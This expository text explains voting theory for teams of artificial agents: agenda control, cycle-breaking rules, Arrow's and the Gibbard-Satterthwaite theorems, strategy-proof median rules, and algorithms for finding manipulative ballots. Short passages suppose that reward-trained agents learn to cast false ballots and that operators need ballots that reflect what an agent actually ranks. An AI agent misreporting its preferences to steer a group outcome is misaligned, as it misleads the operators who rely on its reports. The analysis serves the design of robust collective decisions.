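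Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, explains why the setter can continue to any destination. A *median line* has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. The *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line, and its radius *r* measures how far the group is from having an unbeaten point. For the three robots it is the circle inscribed in their triangle, with its centre at (2, 1.07) and a radius of 1.07 metres. The proof uses two facts:

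- If *r* is greater than zero, every point loses to some point farther from the yolk's centre.
- Every point beats all points that are more than 2*r* farther from the centre than it is.

The setter uses the first fact to lead the group outwards until the current point is more than 2*r* farther out than the destination. It then proposes the destination, which wins because of the second fact.

Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem, often confused with McKelvey's, applies to smooth preferences and concerns continuous paths, along which the plan changes gradually instead of jumping. Miller points out that in two dimensions, a continuous path cannot go much beyond the region where every change would hurt some agent. For the robots, this region is the triangle. A team that adjusts its meeting point by a few centimetres at a time is therefore much harder to steer far from the triangle than one that accepts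 proposals from anywhere on the map.

### How far agenda control reaches

McKelvey's theorem guarantees that a route exists but does not give its length. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, showed that each vote can move the outcome at most 2*r* farther from the yolk's centre. For the three robots this is 2.14 metres, so leading them to a point 100 metres away would take at least 47 votes. By contrast, the setter can move from any plan to any more central one in at most two votes. Three agents are an unusually favourable case for a setter who wants to lead the outcome away from the centre, because with more agents the yolk is typically smaller compared with the spread of ideal points.

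Ordinary restrictions on the agenda limit the setter further. If the default enters the voting last, whatever replaces it must beat it directly, so the outcome can be at most 2*r farther from the centre than the default. Limiting how much a proposal may change the plan also constrains the setter strongly. Feld and colleagues worked out a case with a yolk of radius 1 and a maximum step of 6. In one vote, the setter can move the plan at most 0.58 units farther out if it starts 10 units from the centre, and at most 0.2 units if it starts 30 units away.

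The setter's route also relies on agents that will change plans for a tiny gain. Suppose that changing plans is as bad for each robot as travelling an extra 0.32 metres. The distances from robots 1 and 3's ideal points to (2, 1) add up to 4.24 metres, and no plan can bring that total below 3.61, the distance between the two ideal points. The two robots can therefore save at most 0.63 metres between them, so at least one would save less than 0.32. Neither of the other two pairs can save more, so no plan can beat (2, 1) in a majority vote. The plan (2, 0) could still be beaten, because robots 1 and 3 can save up to 0.70 metres each. Reluctance to switch can therefore keep a group at a good central plan, but the group has to find that plan first.

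Another reply is that farsighted agents will not follow the route. One option *covers* another if it beats that option and also beats everything that option beats. The options that nothing covers form the *uncovered set*. Among the four plans above, P covers Q, because P beats Q and S, and S is the only plan that Q beats. The uncovered set is therefore P, R and S. In the meeting-point problem, the uncovered set lies within 4*r*, or 4.28 metres, of the yolk's centre. The robots' last meeting point is 4.57 metres from the centre, so it is outside the set.

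McKelvey showed in *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social change* (1986) that the uncovered set contains the outcomes of three quite different processes: competition between two candidates, cooperation in small committees, and farsighted voting with an agenda that forms during the process. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast had proved in 1984 that if the setter must announce the whole agenda in advance, farsighted voters will never choose an option that the default covers. Under that rule, the setter in the four-plan example could start from P and get S but not Q.

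That protection disappears when the setter can adapt its proposals, as the three-round example showed. Ali and colleagues found that manipulability almost always holds when a decision has three or more dimensions, but typically does not hold with one or two. A setter that cannot get its way on a meeting place alone might therefore gain by bundling the place with the time.

A group can also keep any single agent from controlling the agenda by drawing a random agent to make each proposal. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) analyzes this procedure. Suppose the options lie on a line from 0 to 1 and the median agent's ideal point is 0.5. If the first proposer gets 0.8 accepted, the next proposer could be from the other side and win with 0.2, which is just as close to the median. The first proposer can avoid this risk by proposing 0.5, which no other option can beat.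 Only agents with extreme preferences would rather take the risk. When preferences are reasonably symmetric, the Condorcet winner emerges within two rounds. The proof assumes a very large group, a known distribution of preferences and options on a line, so it does not cover the three robots.

### Rules that choose despite a cycle

If agents submit complete rankings, the group can make all the pairwise comparisons at once, and no one controls their order. The group then needs a rule for choosing a winner when the results form a cycle, as they did in the 2022 election for a school board seat in Oakland, California. In the pairwise comparisons, Resnick beat Manigo by 557 votes, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

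*Split Cycle*, which Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, proposed, works in two steps:

1. In every cycle, find the win with the smallest margin.
2. Discard all of these wins at the same time. Any option that has no defeats left is a winner.

In Oakland, the rule discards Manigo's 46-vote win over Hutchinson, who then has no defeats and wins. The rule always leaves at least one option undefeated. If every option still had a defeat, tracing the defeats back from option to option would eventually reveal a cycle, but the rule would already have discarded that cycle's weakest win.

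*Ranked pairs* goes through the pairwise wins from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each win unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In Oakland, it accepts Resnick over Manigo, then Hutchinson over Resnick, and rejects Manigo over Hutchinson. The final ranking is Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo.

Under the *Schulze* rule, a chain of wins is as strong as its smallest margin. One option outranks another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. Hutchinson has a chain to Manigo through Resnick with a strength of 299, and the strongest chain back has a strength of 46. Hutchinson also beats Resnick directly by 299, again against 46 in return, and so wins under this rule too.

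With four options, the rules can disagree. Suppose 33 robots rank plans A to D and produce these margins:

| Pairwise win | Margin |
|---|---|
| A over B | 11 |
| D over C | 9 |
| C over B | 7 |
| B over D | 5 |
| A over C | 3 |
| D over A | 1 |

Split Cycle discards B's win over D, the weakest in the cycle B, D, C. It also discards D's win over A, the weakest in both other cycles. That leaves plans A and D undefeated, so the group needs a tiebreak. Ranked pairs accepts the first three wins, rejects B's win over D, and accepts the last two, so D wins. Under Schulze, A has a chain of strength 5 to D through B, while D's only chain to A has strength 1. Schulze therefore picks A, even though a majority prefers D to A.

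Holliday and Pacuit object to indirect defeats of this kind. If no one had proposed plan A, all three rules would have chosen D. Adding A removes D from the Schulze winners, even though A loses to D in a direct comparison. Under Split Cycle, a plan that would have won without the newcomer and beats it directly always stays among the winners. However, Split Cycle also produces more ties, like the one between A and D here.

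The choice among these rules may rarely matter. Todd and Volić compared minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze on sixteen public elections without a Condorcet winner, and the three rules agreed in every case without a tie. But all of these rules leave some power to whoever decides which options appear on the ballot. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) notes that Manigo would have won if Resnick, who lost, had not run.

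### Defaults, deadlines and vetoes

Some groups cannot collect complete rankings, for instance because new plans keep arriving while the agents are working. They need a simpler way to stop revising.

The simplest method is to keep a default plan and hold one vote on replacing it. The group cannot cycle, and a plan can replace the default only if a majority prefers it. The choice of default then strongly affects the outcome. Among the four plans above, only R can replace P, while either P or Q can replace S.

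A limit on the number of rounds also ends the process, but the result can depend on the limit. If the agents start from P and vote sincerely on R, S, Q and P in turn, they reach R after one round, S after two, Q after three and P after four. If the setter can adapt, extra rounds may just give it more opportunity to influence the result. Ali and colleagues concluded that a setter prefers a moderate number of rounds to either a single round or an open-ended process. A fixed deadline several rounds away can therefore be worse for the voters than a single round or no deadline.

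A ban on returning to earlier plans is risky because it would leave the group at Q after three majority votes, with no way back to P. A group that uses such a ban should at least make an exception for any earlier plan that everyone prefers to the current one.

Unanimous consent prevents cycles, because no agent's position can get worse from one vote to the next. But it lets any agent block a change. If the group starts with R, agent 2's favourite, agent 2 will veto every other plan. A high threshold short of unanimity is a compromise. The economist Joseph Greenberg proved that for problems like the meeting point, some option is always unbeaten if a change needs the support of more than two thirds of the agents. With three robots, however, this rule requires unanimity.

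*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) sets up this choice between majority and unanimity for three language-model representatives. One makes an opening offer, the other two make counteroffers, and the first then makes a final offer on which all three vote. If the final offer fails, a fallback plan takes effect. The experiment records a "harmful exclusion" whenever the group carries out a plan that leaves someone worse off than the fallback would. Two representatives can impose such a plan on the third under majority rule, but under unanimity it passes only if the representative that stands to lose votes for it.

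## What no voting rule can achieve: the theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite

Every voting rule described so far has some defect. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote down conditions that a good rule ought to meet and proved that no rule meets them all when there are three or more options. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related result, that under almost every rule that picks a single option, a voter can sometimes get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences.

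### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem is about rules that combine the agents' rankings into one ranking for the group. Let *x* Rᵢ *y* mean that agent *i* likes *x* at least as much as *y*, and let *x* Pᵢ *y* mean that it strictly prefers *x*. The rule *f* takes the profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) and returns a group relation R, whose strict part is P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions:

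| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule accepts every combination of rankings, including rankings with ties. | *f* has a value for every profile (R₁, …, Rₙ). |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. | For all *x* and *y*, *x* R *y* or *y* R *x*. If *x* R *y* and *y* R *z*, then *x* R *z*. |
| Weak Pareto | If every agent prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranks *x* above *y*. | If *x* Pᵢ *y* for every *i*, then *x* P *y*. |
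| Non-dictatorship | No single agent's strict preferences always prevail. | There is no *j* such that, in every profile and for all *x* and *y*, *x* Pⱼ *y* implies *x* P *y*. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of *x* and *y* depends only on how each agent orders *x* and *y*. | If every agent orders *x* and *y* the same way in two profiles, *f* orders them the same way in both. |

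Arrow proved that if there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of agents, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

Any four of Arrow's five conditions can be satisfied together. Pairwise majority violates only social ordering, and the Borda count violates only independence. A rule that copies agent 1's ranking violates only non-dictatorship, and a rule that ignores the ballots and always returns the same ranking violates only weak Pareto. Giving up unrestricted domain also makes the other four compatible, as the case of single-peaked preferences will show.

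An agent can be a "dictator" in Arrow's sense even if it has one vote like everyone else. Suppose two of three agents are copies of one program and always submit the same ranking. Pairwise majority then always produces that ranking, so each copy meets the definition of a dictator.

### A proof through the pivotal agent

In *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Geanakoplos (2005) starts from a rule that meets the other four conditions and finds its dictator in four steps.

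1. **If every agent ranks plan B either first or last, the group must also rank it first or last.** Suppose instead that the group puts some plan A level with B or higher, and some plan C level with B or lower. Now let every agent move C above A. Since B is at one end of every ranking, this changes nobody's order of A and B or of B and C. By independence, the group still ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, so it ranks A at least as high as C. But every agent now prefers C to A, so weak Pareto puts C above A, which is a contradiction.
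2. **Some agent can move B from the bottom of the group's ranking to the top.** Start with B last on every ballot, so that the group ranks it last. Then let the agents move B to first place one after another. When all have done so, the group ranks B first. At some point an agent's move first lifts B off the bottom, and by step 1 it must go straight to the top. This is the pivotal agent.
3. **The pivotal agent decides between A and C.** The table below shows the case of three agents in which agent 2 is pivotal. In the test profile, agents 1 and 3 may order A and C however they like. Every agent orders A and B as it did before the pivotal move, so the group puts A above B. Every agent orders B and C as it did after the move, so the group puts B above C. The group therefore puts A above C, as agent 2 does, and by independence it will do so in any profile where agent 2 prefers A to C.
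4. **The pivotal agent also decides pairs that include B.** Repeating the argument with C in place of B produces an agent that decides between A and B. But agent 2's move in step 2 changed the group's order of A and B while everyone else stood still, so the deciding agent must be agent 2.

| Profile | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pivotal move | B first | B last | B last | B last |
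| After the pivotal move | B first | B first | B last | B first |
| Test | B first | A, B, C | B last | A, B, C |

### Ranking plans in a team

A team may want a full ranking because plans can fail. If the warehouse robots agree on the order B, A, C, they can switch to A without another vote if B proves impossible. Arrow's theorem implies that any acceptable rule for producing such rankings will sometimes let opinions about one plan change the order of two others.

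In the earlier group of five robots, three rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A, so B wins under Borda by seven points to six. If the last two robots learn that C is worse than they thought and now rank B over A over C, A wins by eight points to seven, even though no robot has changed its mind about whether A is better than B.

Relaxing the demand for a ranking does not help much. The team could require only that strict group preferences be transitive, so X might tie with Y and Y with Z even though X beats Z. Gibbard showed that, under Arrow's other conditions, such a rule always creates an oligarchy, a set of agents that gets its way whenever its members agree. Each member can also stop the group from strictly preferring an option they like less.

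Arrow later said he had proved only that every system can work badly at times. How much this should worry a team depends largely on whether independence of irrelevant alternatives is a reasonable requirement.

Arrow defended this condition with the case of a candidate who dies after the poll. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. Borda can fail this test too. In the original profile of the five robots, B comes first, but if C becomes impossible and the robots recount without it, A wins three to two. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this seems to be a different problem. A death shortens the list of candidates and leaves everyone's preferences unchanged, while Arrow's condition compares two sets of preferences over the same list.

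Arrow also argued that nobody can observe preferences among unavailable options, but this gives no reason to ignore preferences about options on the ballot. The political scientist Gerry Mackie illustrates this with the American presidential election of 2000. Whether the public preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush had nothing to do with its opinion of Abraham Lincoln. But Ralph Nader was a candidate, and Arrow's condition excludes opinions about him too.

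Preferences about third options can also be useful information. The economist Marc Fleurbaey gives the example of Ann, who has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob, who has three apples and eleven oranges. To tell whether either envies the other, we have to know whether each would prefer to swap baskets. A rule that satisfies independence cannot use this information when it compares the present allocation with one other than the swap.

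Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, calls Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives condition "unjustifiably strong". He weakens it and adds May's conditions for majority rule and a mild consistency requirement. The impossibility then disappears, and the Borda count is the rule that satisfies all the conditions.

A better argument for independence, made by the political scientist Iain McLean, is that rules without it are grossly open to manipulation through false ballots. A team therefore has little reason to insist on independence if its members are honest and its list of plans is fixed, but it has more reason if its members might lie.

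### A false ballot under Borda

Three agents use Borda to choose among four plans, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places. Their true preferences are:

| Agent | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | A | C | D |
| 3 | B | A | D | C |

If all three vote sincerely, B wins by one point. Agent 1 can prevent this by moving B to the bottom of its ballot:

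| Agent 1's ballot | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (sincere) | 7 | 8 | 2 | 1 | B |
| A, C, D, B (false) | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | A |

Plan A's score is unchanged, but B has lost two points. Moving B down by only one place would have left the two plans tied at seven. The false ballot reverses the group's order of A and B, even though no agent's order of the two has changed. The manipulation therefore exploits the dependence that Arrow's condition forbids.

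Agent 1 needs to know roughly how the others will vote, and the trick can fail if they vote strategically too. Suppose agent 2 submits B, C, D, A and agent 3 submits B, D, C, A. Plan B then wins with six points, and plan C, which nobody truly ranks above third, comes second with five. When critics raised this kind of problem, Borda reportedly replied that his scheme was intended only for honest men.

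### The Gibbard and Satterthwaite theorem

Other rules have the same weakness. Let *F* be a voting rule that uses rankings. In the notation of *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011), *x*ᵢ is agent *i*'s true ranking and *x*₋ᵢ is everyone else's ballots. Agent *i* can manipulate *F* if it prefers *F*(*x*ᵢ′, *x*₋ᵢ) to *F*(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ) for some false ranking *x*ᵢ′. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no agent can manipulate it in any profile.

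Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states the theorem as follows. Any rule that uses ranked ballots, without chance, to select a single alternative has at least one of three properties:

- An agent can manipulate it in some profile.
- It is dictatorial, meaning that one agent always gets its first choice among the possible outcomes.
- It has at most two possible outcomes.

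The theorem does not reveal how often an opportunity to manipulate arises, only that at least one profile contains one.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem follows from Arrow's. Suppose that a rule is strategy-proof, that each of three or more options wins in some profile, and that no agent is indifferent between options. The proof uses the rule to build a group ranking that meets Arrow's conditions.

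1. **A winner keeps winning if no option overtakes it.** Suppose *x* wins, and then an agent changes its ballot without moving any option from below *x* to above it. If *y* won instead, there would be two possibilities. If the new ballot ranks *x* above *y*, an agent whose true ranking is the new one would gain by submitting the old one. If the new ballot ranks *y* above *x*, so did the old one, and an agent whose true ranking is the old one would gain by submitting the new one. Both contradict strategy-proofness, so *x* still wins. It follows that an option wins whenever every agent ranks it first.
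2. **The rule can compare any two options.** To compare *x* and *y*, move both to the top of every ballot, keep each agent's order of the two, and see which wins. No other option *z* can win. If it did, it would by step 1 still win after every agent moved *x* to first place, but then *x* has to win.
3. **The comparisons satisfy independence and weak Pareto.** By step 1, rearranging the options below the top two has no effect. If every agent prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* is first on every ballot and wins.
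4. **The comparisons never form a cycle.** Put *x*, *y* and *z* at the top of every ballot. One of them wins, say *x*. It still wins when *z* drops to third place, so it beats *y*, and by the same reasoning it beats *z*. Every set of three options therefore contains one that beats the other two.
5. **The rule has a dictator.** By Arrow's theorem, one agent decides all the comparisons. Suppose *y* won a vote although this agent preferred *x*. By step 1, *y* would still win after *x* and *y* moved to the top of every ballot, so *y* would beat *x* in the comparison, which is impossible.

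Friedgut and colleagues made this link quantitative for three options. They showed that if a random false ballot rarely gets the voter a better outcome, the rule is close to a dictatorship or to a rule with only two possible outcomes.

Designers can avoid the theorem's result by limiting the choice to two options, using chance, restricting the preferences that agents can have, or adding payments such as the Clarke tax.

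### Two options

Under majority rule with two plans, a false ballot can only help the plan its sender likes less. But some agent must first cut the list to two, and that agent may then control the outcome.

A series of two-way votes does not avoid the problem, because more than two plans can win the series. Agents that look ahead may then vote against the plan they prefer, as agent 3 did in the earlier four-plan agenda.

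### Choosing by lot

A voting rule that uses a lottery can ensure that agents gain nothing by misreporting their preferences, however many options there are. Gibbard describes two such rules. In one, the group draws a ballot at random and carries out its first choice. An agent's ballot matters only if the group draws it, and then the agent gets whatever it put first. In the other, the group draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them using the ballots already collected.

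The earlier group of nine robots has four that rank A over B over C, three that rank C over B over A, and two that rank B over C over A. The two procedures give them these chances:

| Procedure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one ballot | 4/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 |
| Draw two plans and take a majority vote | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a lottery over simple rules, each of which either depends on only one agent's ballot or can choose between only two fixed options. He considered such rules "grossly defective" for making community decisions.

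Drawing two plans can produce a winner that every agent ranks below another plan. In the Borda example, the group would draw C and D one time in six, and C would then win, although all three agents prefer both A and B to C. If the group requires that an option have no chance of winning when every agent prefers the same alternative to it, the only strategy-proof rules for three or more options are *random dictatorships*. These draw one agent's ballot, with fixed chances that may differ between agents, and pick that agent's first choice.

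Random dictatorship often fails to choose a good compromise. Plan B is the nine robots' Condorcet winner, yet it has the smallest chance of winning when they draw one ballot at random. Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that no strategy-proof lottery rule always selects the Condorcet winner. They therefore study rules that guarantee it a minimum chance of winning.

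The waste can be large even with two robots. Suppose plan A saves the first robot ten minutes and the second none, plan B does the reverse, and plan C saves each of them nine minutes. Drawing a ballot at random never selects C, so it saves each robot only five minutes on average. Gibbard showed that with three or more options, a strategy-proof rule that always avoids this kind of waste must have a fixed dictator.

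Ties in agents' rankings cause further problems. Many robots, for example, will be indifferent between two plans if neither affects their route. A lottery is *efficient* here if no other lottery is better for some agent and at least as good for all the others. An agent finds one lottery at least as good as another if, for every option, it gives at least as high a chance of an outcome the agent ranks no lower than that option. With strict rankings, random dictatorship is both efficient and strategy-proof. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties keeps both properties, even with a much weaker form of strategy-proofness.

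A lottery is easiest to accept for frequent, minor decisions, where the luck evens out. It requires a source of random numbers that no agent can predict or control.

### Single-peaked preferences and the median

Suppose five robots travelling in convoy prefer speeds of 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 kilometres an hour respectively. Each likes other speeds less the further they are from its ideal in either direction, so their preferences are single-peaked. If the group adopts the median of the reported ideals, it travels at 7 kilometres an hour.

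The robot that prefers 9 cannot raise this speed. If it reports 15, the median is still 7. It could change the result only by reporting a speed below 7, which would slow the convoy further. Similarly, the robots that prefer 2 and 3 could change the result only by raising the speed, and the robot in the middle already has its ideal speed. The median rule is therefore strategy-proof.

A robot can manipulate the mean by misreporting its preference. With honest reports the mean is 5.8, but the fastest robot can raise it to 7 by reporting 15, or to 9, the value it prefers, by reporting 25.

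Single-peaked preferences also remove the obstacle Arrow later identified. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with such preferences and an odd number of agents, pairwise majority always produces a ranking with the median agent's ideal at the top. In the convoy, the robots at 2, 3 and 7 prefer 7 to any higher speed, and the robots at 7, 8 and 9 prefer it to any lower one.

When the number of agents is even, there is no single middle value. In 1980, Hervé Moulin solved this by adding "phantom" voters, fixed ballots that the designer chooses in advance. If four robots prefer speeds of 2, 3, 8 and 9 and the phantom is at 5, the group travels at 5.

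A designer can also use phantoms to make the rule more cautious. With five robots and four phantoms at zero, the median of all nine values is the lowest speed that any robot reports, here 2. With all four phantoms at a very high speed, it is the highest reported speed, here 9. With two at zero and two at the very high speed, it is the median of the robots' reports. All these rules are strategy-proof. In *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures*, Todo, Okada and Yokoo describe Moulin's family as the only rules for this setting that use no randomness, treat agents alike, are strategy-proof and never choose an option when another would be better for some agent and worse for none.

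The main limitation is that the preferences must actually be single-peaked. A robot with two efficient gears might prefer a speed of 3, like 8 almost as much, and otherwise like a speed less the further it is from the nearer of 3 and 8. The other four robots report 2, 5, 7 and 9. If the robot honestly reports 3, the median is 5, but if it reports 8, the median is 7, which it prefers.

The options also need to form a line. Suppose agents must agree on an hour for daily maintenance. The 24 hours form a circle, because midnight is as close to 11 p.m. as to 1 a.m. Todo and colleagues cite a proof that on a circle of at least 22 points, any strategy-proof rule that allows every point to win is nearly dictatorial. On a continuous circle, any rule that is both strategy-proof and efficient is fully dictatorial. They also note that a designer can hardly change the structure of the agents' preferences,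 because these are private information.

Some two-dimensional problems still have a strategy-proof rule. The three robots that needed a meeting point had ideal points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3). Taking the median of each coordinate gives (2, 0), and no robot that cares only about straight-line distance can gain by lying. But as shown earlier, (2, 0) can lose a majority vote to another point, so a strategy-proof rule can choose a plan that loses a pairwise vote. The method can also stop being strategy-proof if a robot's preferred position along one axis depends on the position along the other.

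### Why score ballots escape only one of the theorems

Arrow's framework lets agents submit only rankings. If agents instead give each option a grade or a number, a rule can meet versions of all five conditions. One such rule ranks options by their median grade, at least when the number of agents is odd. The order of A and B then depends only on their own grades, not on any agent's grade for C. The same is true if options are ranked by total score. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover grades such as "good" and "very bad" and that they change the nature of voting.

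Grading avoids Arrow's theorem only if the grades mean the same thing to every agent. If agents use very different thresholds for "good", their grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. The economist Amartya Sen similarly found that numerical utilities, which measure how strongly each agent prefers one option to another, do not avoid the impossibility unless they are comparable between agents.

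Rescaling every ballot to run from zero to one makes the numbers look comparable, but it brings back the dependence on third options. Suppose two robots estimate how many minutes each plan would save them:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Robot 2 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

After rescaling, A totals 1.4 and B totals 1.6, so B wins. If robot 1 raises its estimate for C from zero to five minutes, its rescaled score for B falls from 0.6 to 0.2. B's total drops to 1.2 and A wins, although neither robot has changed its estimate for A or B.

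Score ballots remain open to manipulation even if all agents use the same scale. Three agents give honest scores out of ten:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Agent 3 | 7 | 6 |

B wins by 24 to 21 on total score and by 8 to 7 on median score. If agent 1 lowers its score for B to zero, A wins by 21 to 16 on total score and by 7 to 6 on median score. Gibbard's original 1973 result covers such cases because it applies to any form of ballot. If a deterministic procedure has at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, some agent's best ballot must sometimes depend on how the others vote.

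### Does manipulation do any harm?

*In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) argues that democracies should not worry about manipulation. It answers two kinds of objection, that manipulation is dishonest and that it makes decisions less transparent.

On dishonesty, they distinguish between sincere and insincere manipulation. A supporter of Ralph Nader who voted for Al Gore to stop George W. Bush did want Gore to win, given that Nader could not. Similarly, someone who buys beer because champagne is too expensive is not lying about a preference for beer. The warehouse robots that preferred the dumpster would also be sincere if they voted for the spare bay to keep the object away from the loading dock. Agent 1's ballot in the Borda example is insincere because it ranks C and D above B, though the agent wants neither.

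Dowding and van Hees prove that a rule allows only sincere manipulation if and only if a winning option always still wins after some agents move it to the top of their ballots, however they reorder the options below it. Plurality meets this condition, but a small change to the rule can make it fail. In one of their examples, a default option X wins unless some other option has more first places than any rival. One agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and Z is about to win with two votes. If the agent votes for Y, Y and Z tie, and X wins by default. Many teams of agents would naturally keep their current plan after a tie, which would expose them to this kind of insincere manipulation.

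On transparency, Dowding and van Hees reply to five objections from Satterthwaite's doctoral thesis:

| Satterthwaite's objection | Dowding and van Hees's reply |
|---|---|
| Skilled voters gain an unfair advantage. | The fault lies in unequal information, and the chance to gain encourages voters to learn. |
| Voters waste effort on finding out others' preferences. | Learning what others want is part of good politics. |
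| Voters have a reason to hide their preferences. | They can also gain from deception in two-option votes, where no false ballot pays. |
| A representative's votes no longer reveal what the representative wants. | Constituents mainly need to know how their representative votes. |
| Results become hard to predict. | Unpredictability gives voters even more reason to inform themselves. |

They regard unpredictability as perhaps the strongest of these objections, and concede that the price of manipulation may be very high in some cases.

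These replies are much weaker for artificial agents. People may become better citizens by studying their neighbours' views, but a delivery robot gains no such benefit from modelling its rivals, and the computing costs money. Unequal skill could also be harder to correct, since an owner with more computing power can search through more false ballots. The objection about voting records also becomes more serious, because an operator who reads a robot's ballots to find out why it keeps choosing slow routes needs to know what its program actually ranks highest.

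Manipulation does not always make the outcome worse. In the warehouse, two false ballots under plurality would have elected the Condorcet winner, whereas agent 1's false ballot under Borda defeated it. Dowding and van Hees also cite simulations in which strategic voting under some well-known rules led to higher average utility than sincere voting. The damage therefore depends on the rule and on who can manipulate it.

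### When one designer controls every agent

If one designer programs every agent to vote sincerely, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem matters little in practice, because it concerns what an agent could gain by lying and these agents never lie. The designer can then choose a rule such as Borda or Kemeny for the quality of its results. Arrow's theorem still applies in full, since it assumes honest rankings and concerns only how to combine them.

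Even if the designer owns all the robots, training each one with rewards for its own deliveries may unintentionally teach it to misreport its preferences when it votes.

Giving the agents a common goal does not remove the incentive to vote dishonestly either. Suppose all three agents in the Borda example want to clear the aisle as fast as possible, and their rankings differ only because their estimates do. Agent 1 believes that A is the fastest plan, so if it is programmed to do whatever it expects to be best for the group, it has the same reason as a selfish agent to put B last. The designer has to require honest ballots specifically, and check that each ballot matches the agent's own estimates.

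## How hard and how common manipulation is for a machine

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that voters can sometimes get a better result by casting a false ballot, but not how hard it is to find such a ballot. If finding one took centuries of computing, the theorem would matter little in practice. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed protecting votes with rules under which a computer can quickly find the winner but not a false ballot that helps the voter. They compared this to cryptography, where the intended reader can decipher a message easily and an eavesdropper cannot.

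### Finding a false ballot

Bartholdi and colleagues asked whether an agent that knows everyone else's ballots can cast a ballot that makes a given plan win. An agent that wants to manipulate the vote can ask this about each plan it prefers to the one that would win if it voted sincerely. Real agents rarely know all the other ballots, but a rule that is hard to manipulate even with this knowledge would offer strong protection.

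For many rules, a simple "greedy" procedure answers the question:

1. Put A in first place.
2. Look for a plan that can take the next free place without stopping A from winning, and put it there.
3. Repeat the second step until the ballot is full. If no remaining plan fits, no ballot can make A win.

In the earlier Borda example with four plans, agent 2 votes B, A, C, D and agent 3 votes B, A, D, C. Together they give B six points, A four, and C and D one each. Agent 1 wants A to win outright, and the procedure fills its ballot like this:

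| Place | Points | Plan | Plan's final score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | A | 7 | A is the plan that should win |
| Second | 2 | C | 3 | B would reach 8 here and win |
| Third | 1 | D | 2 | B would reach 7 here and tie |
| Fourth | 0 | B | 6 | B is the only plan left |

This is the false ballot that beat B in the previous section. With ten plans, the procedure needs fewer than a hundred tests.

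The procedure always finds a winning ballot if one exists. Suppose it stopped early even though there was a winning ballot. Let U be the unplaced plan that the winning ballot ranks highest. That ballot puts every other unplaced plan below U, so it ranks U at least as high as the free place where the procedure stopped. A wins even with U that high, so the procedure could have put U in the free place and would not have stopped.

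The proof works for any rule that scores each option, as long as an agent can never lower an option's score by ranking it above more of the others. Plurality, Borda, minimax and Copeland all meet this condition.

Bartholdi and colleagues found an exception in a version of Copeland's rule that chess federations use. It breaks ties by adding up the Copeland scores of the opponents each tied option has beaten. If ranking X above Y makes X win that comparison, every option that has beaten X gets a better tie-break score. Helping one option can therefore help its rivals, so the manipulator cannot fill its ballot one place at a time. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a winning ballot under this rule is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

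### Hard rules and larger coalitions

Manipulating instant runoff, ranked pairs or Nanson's rule is also NP-hard for a single agent. Borda and minimax are easy for one agent to manipulate, but manipulating them is NP-hard for two agents who coordinate their ballots. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) proved the Borda result, and one of its examples shows why a second manipulator makes the problem harder. Two honest agents vote C, A, B, D and B, C, A, D, which gives A three points, B four, C five and D none. A coalition wants D to win, and ties break in its favor.

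The obvious method is to write one ballot at a time, ranking D first and then the other plans from lowest current score to highest. This takes three manipulators. But two are enough if they vote D, B, A, C and D, A, C, B, because all four plans then have six points and D wins the tie. The coalition has to plan both ballots together so that no rival ends up with more than six points.

This hardness gives Borda little protection. The one-at-a-time method needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum, so a coalition with one spare member can always find winning ballots quickly. An owner who can copy agents can easily add that member. Davies and colleagues also tested a method that fills in all the ballots together, giving high scores to the rivals that can gain the most points without overtaking the favourite. It found the smallest possible coalition in 99% of 32,502 random elections with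 4 to 128 candidates.

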